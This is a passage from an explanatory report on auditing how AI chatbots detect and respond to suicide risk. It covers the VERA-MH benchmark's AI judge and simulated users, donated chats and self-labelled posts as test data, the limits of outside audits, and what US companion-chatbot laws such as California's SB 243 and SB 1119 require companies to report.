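*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with clinicians, using an earlier version with 10 personas. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three reading each one. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81, so it was about as reliable as another clinician would have been. All six worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring rules, which may have raised both figures.

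The AI judges agreed strongly with clinicians on average but still made serious errors. They caught only 77–85% of the ratings that clinicians had placed in the most harmful category, depending on the model. Agreement also appeared lower in conversations where users disclosed less, which an audit of implied distress would need to judge, though those samples were small.

The simulated users were a bigger problem. The researchers had told each one to disclose a little, a moderate amount or a lot, but clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level only 36.5% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing. Most of the mismatches were by one level. The clinicians' ratings of risk matched the intended level more often, 72% of the time, but when they didn't match, they were nearly always lower. The clinicians rated the users' communication as only "somewhat realistic"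 and mentioned that the users repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce the repetition.

These simulated users don't vary systematically in culture or dialect. The early personas specified race or ethnicity, but the current set has no race category, and the model playing the user never receives the persona's name. Belli and colleagues left these out because of a reasonable concern that the model might rely on stereotypes. The conversations are all in English, and the personas mostly reflect people and values in the United States. The researchers caution against machine-translating the test, partly because indirect references to suicide differ between languages.

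VERA-MH therefore can't detect most of the gaps an audit would look for. Even if half of the 90 at-risk personas wrote in another dialect, there would be only 45 per group. But its judge can score conversations from elsewhere, so auditors could keep the judge and replace the simulated users with messages from community writers. They would first have to check the judge against in-group readers, because if the judge and the chatbot both misread an idiom, the judge would mark the miss as a success.

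### Simulations, donated chats and self-labelled posts

The main alternatives to simulated users are real conversations that people donate and posts whose writers have tagged their own mood.

| Source | How auditors know the risk | Realism | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | They set it in advance | A model's idea of how people write | No real person exposed |
| Donated chats | They interview the donor | Real messages to an assistant, from people willing to share them | Very sensitive, and may identify friends and relatives |
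| Self-labelled posts | They have only the writer's mood tag | Real words, but written for other people | Writers may not expect this use |

Donated chats most closely resemble the conversations a detector has to assess. Qadir's team has shown that young people will donate private Instagram messages, and researchers could ask for conversations with AI assistants in the same way. But the donors would not be representative of all users. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many users avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and someone with that fear is unlikely to hand over a transcript. Chats from users who have died could be donated only if their families had access to the accounts.

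Another problem with donated chats is that donors interviewed months later have to remember how they felt on the day. It would be better to recruit people first, interview them regularly and collect their chats as they go. Researchers would need a plan for helping anyone whose interview revealed immediate danger. That help might lower the person's risk, but withholding it would be unethical.

Donated chats also contain the old assistant's replies, which doesn't matter for a classifier that reads only the user's messages. But a new assistant might have replied differently, and the user might then have written something else. Anthropic handled this by having newer models continue conversations that older ones had begun. This method is better for testing how well a model recovers from earlier replies than how well it first detects distress.

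Posts that users label themselves, such as those on TalkLife, are plentiful, and the labels don't depend on a reader noticing distress. But a "Lonely" tag doesn't measure suicide risk, and people may write differently to strangers on a social network than to an assistant.

Privacy rules can limit which detectors researchers test, as they did with the TalkLife posts. A company could address this by running its detector in a secure system and returning only the counts for each group. Removing personal details also helps, and the Lebanese helpline did this before passing on its transcripts. But software that rewrites a message to disguise its author could erase the dialect or idiom that the audit is meant to examine.

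### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test replies through the API and banners through the app, but they can't see a classifier's scores, its threshold or the conversations that reviewers dismissed. So they can't tell whether a missed message scored just below the threshold or far below it, and the two cases need different fixes.

A company can see all of this, but it doesn't know which unflagged users were at risk. A good audit therefore needs both the company's access to its own system and information about the users from someone outside the company. Such cooperation is rare. Saltz and Leibowicz describe AI companies working on suicide prevention largely in isolation, because legal concerns and competition discourage them from sharing information.

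If auditors publish every test message, developers can train on them, and the next audit will overestimate how well the detector works. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their fixed personas. Publishing the messages that a detector missed could also show people how to evade detection. Auditors can instead publish their method and overall results, keep some test messages secret, and share the missed messages privately with the company.

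### What the law makes companies report

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but it could cover some general assistants as well as companion apps. The law requires companies to refer users who express suicidal ideation or self-harm to a crisis service, and to publish details of their protocols (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

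From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must give the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year and the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing harmful replies. The statute limits the report to this information, so it does not require a count or estimate of misses, a false-alarm rate, or a breakdown by language or group.

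A count of referrals doesn't measure how well a detector works. The detector in the earlier example flagged about 1,134 of 100,000 people, finding 135 of the 150 at risk and raising 999 false alarms. Another detector might find 75 of the 150 and raise 1,059 false alarms. If each flag led to one referral, the companies using these detectors would both report 1,134 referrals, although the second detector had missed five times as many people at risk. A company could also double its count by showing the banner twice to the same users.

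SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but sets no minimum recall and doesn't define what evidence is enough. A regulator or court could decide that a method tested only on explicit English messages falls short, though the text doesn't require that reading. The duty to refer depends on the user *expressing* suicidal ideation, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who only hints at it. The law limits what the state report can contain, but doesn't stop a company from publishing its recall elsewhere.

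New York's law has been in force since November 2025. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties to detect and address suicidal ideation, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to an AI. It mentions no duty to report figures, so New York's law appears to give the public even less information than California's. Holt's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed a further law on chatbots and child safety in October 2026.

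Washington and Oregon have followed California's approach with laws that take effect in January 2027. Washington's HB 2225 requires "reasonable methods" to identify expressions of suicidal ideation, and companies must disclose their crisis referral notifications for the previous year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) describes the annual reports in both states as covering the protocol and the number of referrals, without personal information. Oregon's figures go to the state health authority, which will create a public record, according to the nonprofit Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. None of these summaries mentions missed cases.

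California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, goes further for children (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise any evaluations of the harms the law covers, including severe psychological harm and unlawful discrimination. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing no other tests. For example, one that used only VERA-MH would have to explain why that was enough, given that the version clinicians checked had no simulated users under 18.

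Independent audits follow by January 2029 and then every two years, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary documents and must describe the company's safeguards and how they were tested. This could give someone outside the company a first look at how it measures detection. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, which doesn't require it to measure recall, overall or for any group. The public will see only a high-level summary. The state's attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

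Other parts of SB 1119 could reveal some misses. Companies must let third parties report incidents involving a child's safety, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by 2028. A parent could use either to report a crisis that the chatbot overlooked. If a company knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Auditors who obtained those records could check whether the detector had flagged the child. Such cases would be few and would come mostly from families who knew about the chats and were willing to complain. They could prove that a detector misses people, but not how often it does or whom it misses most.
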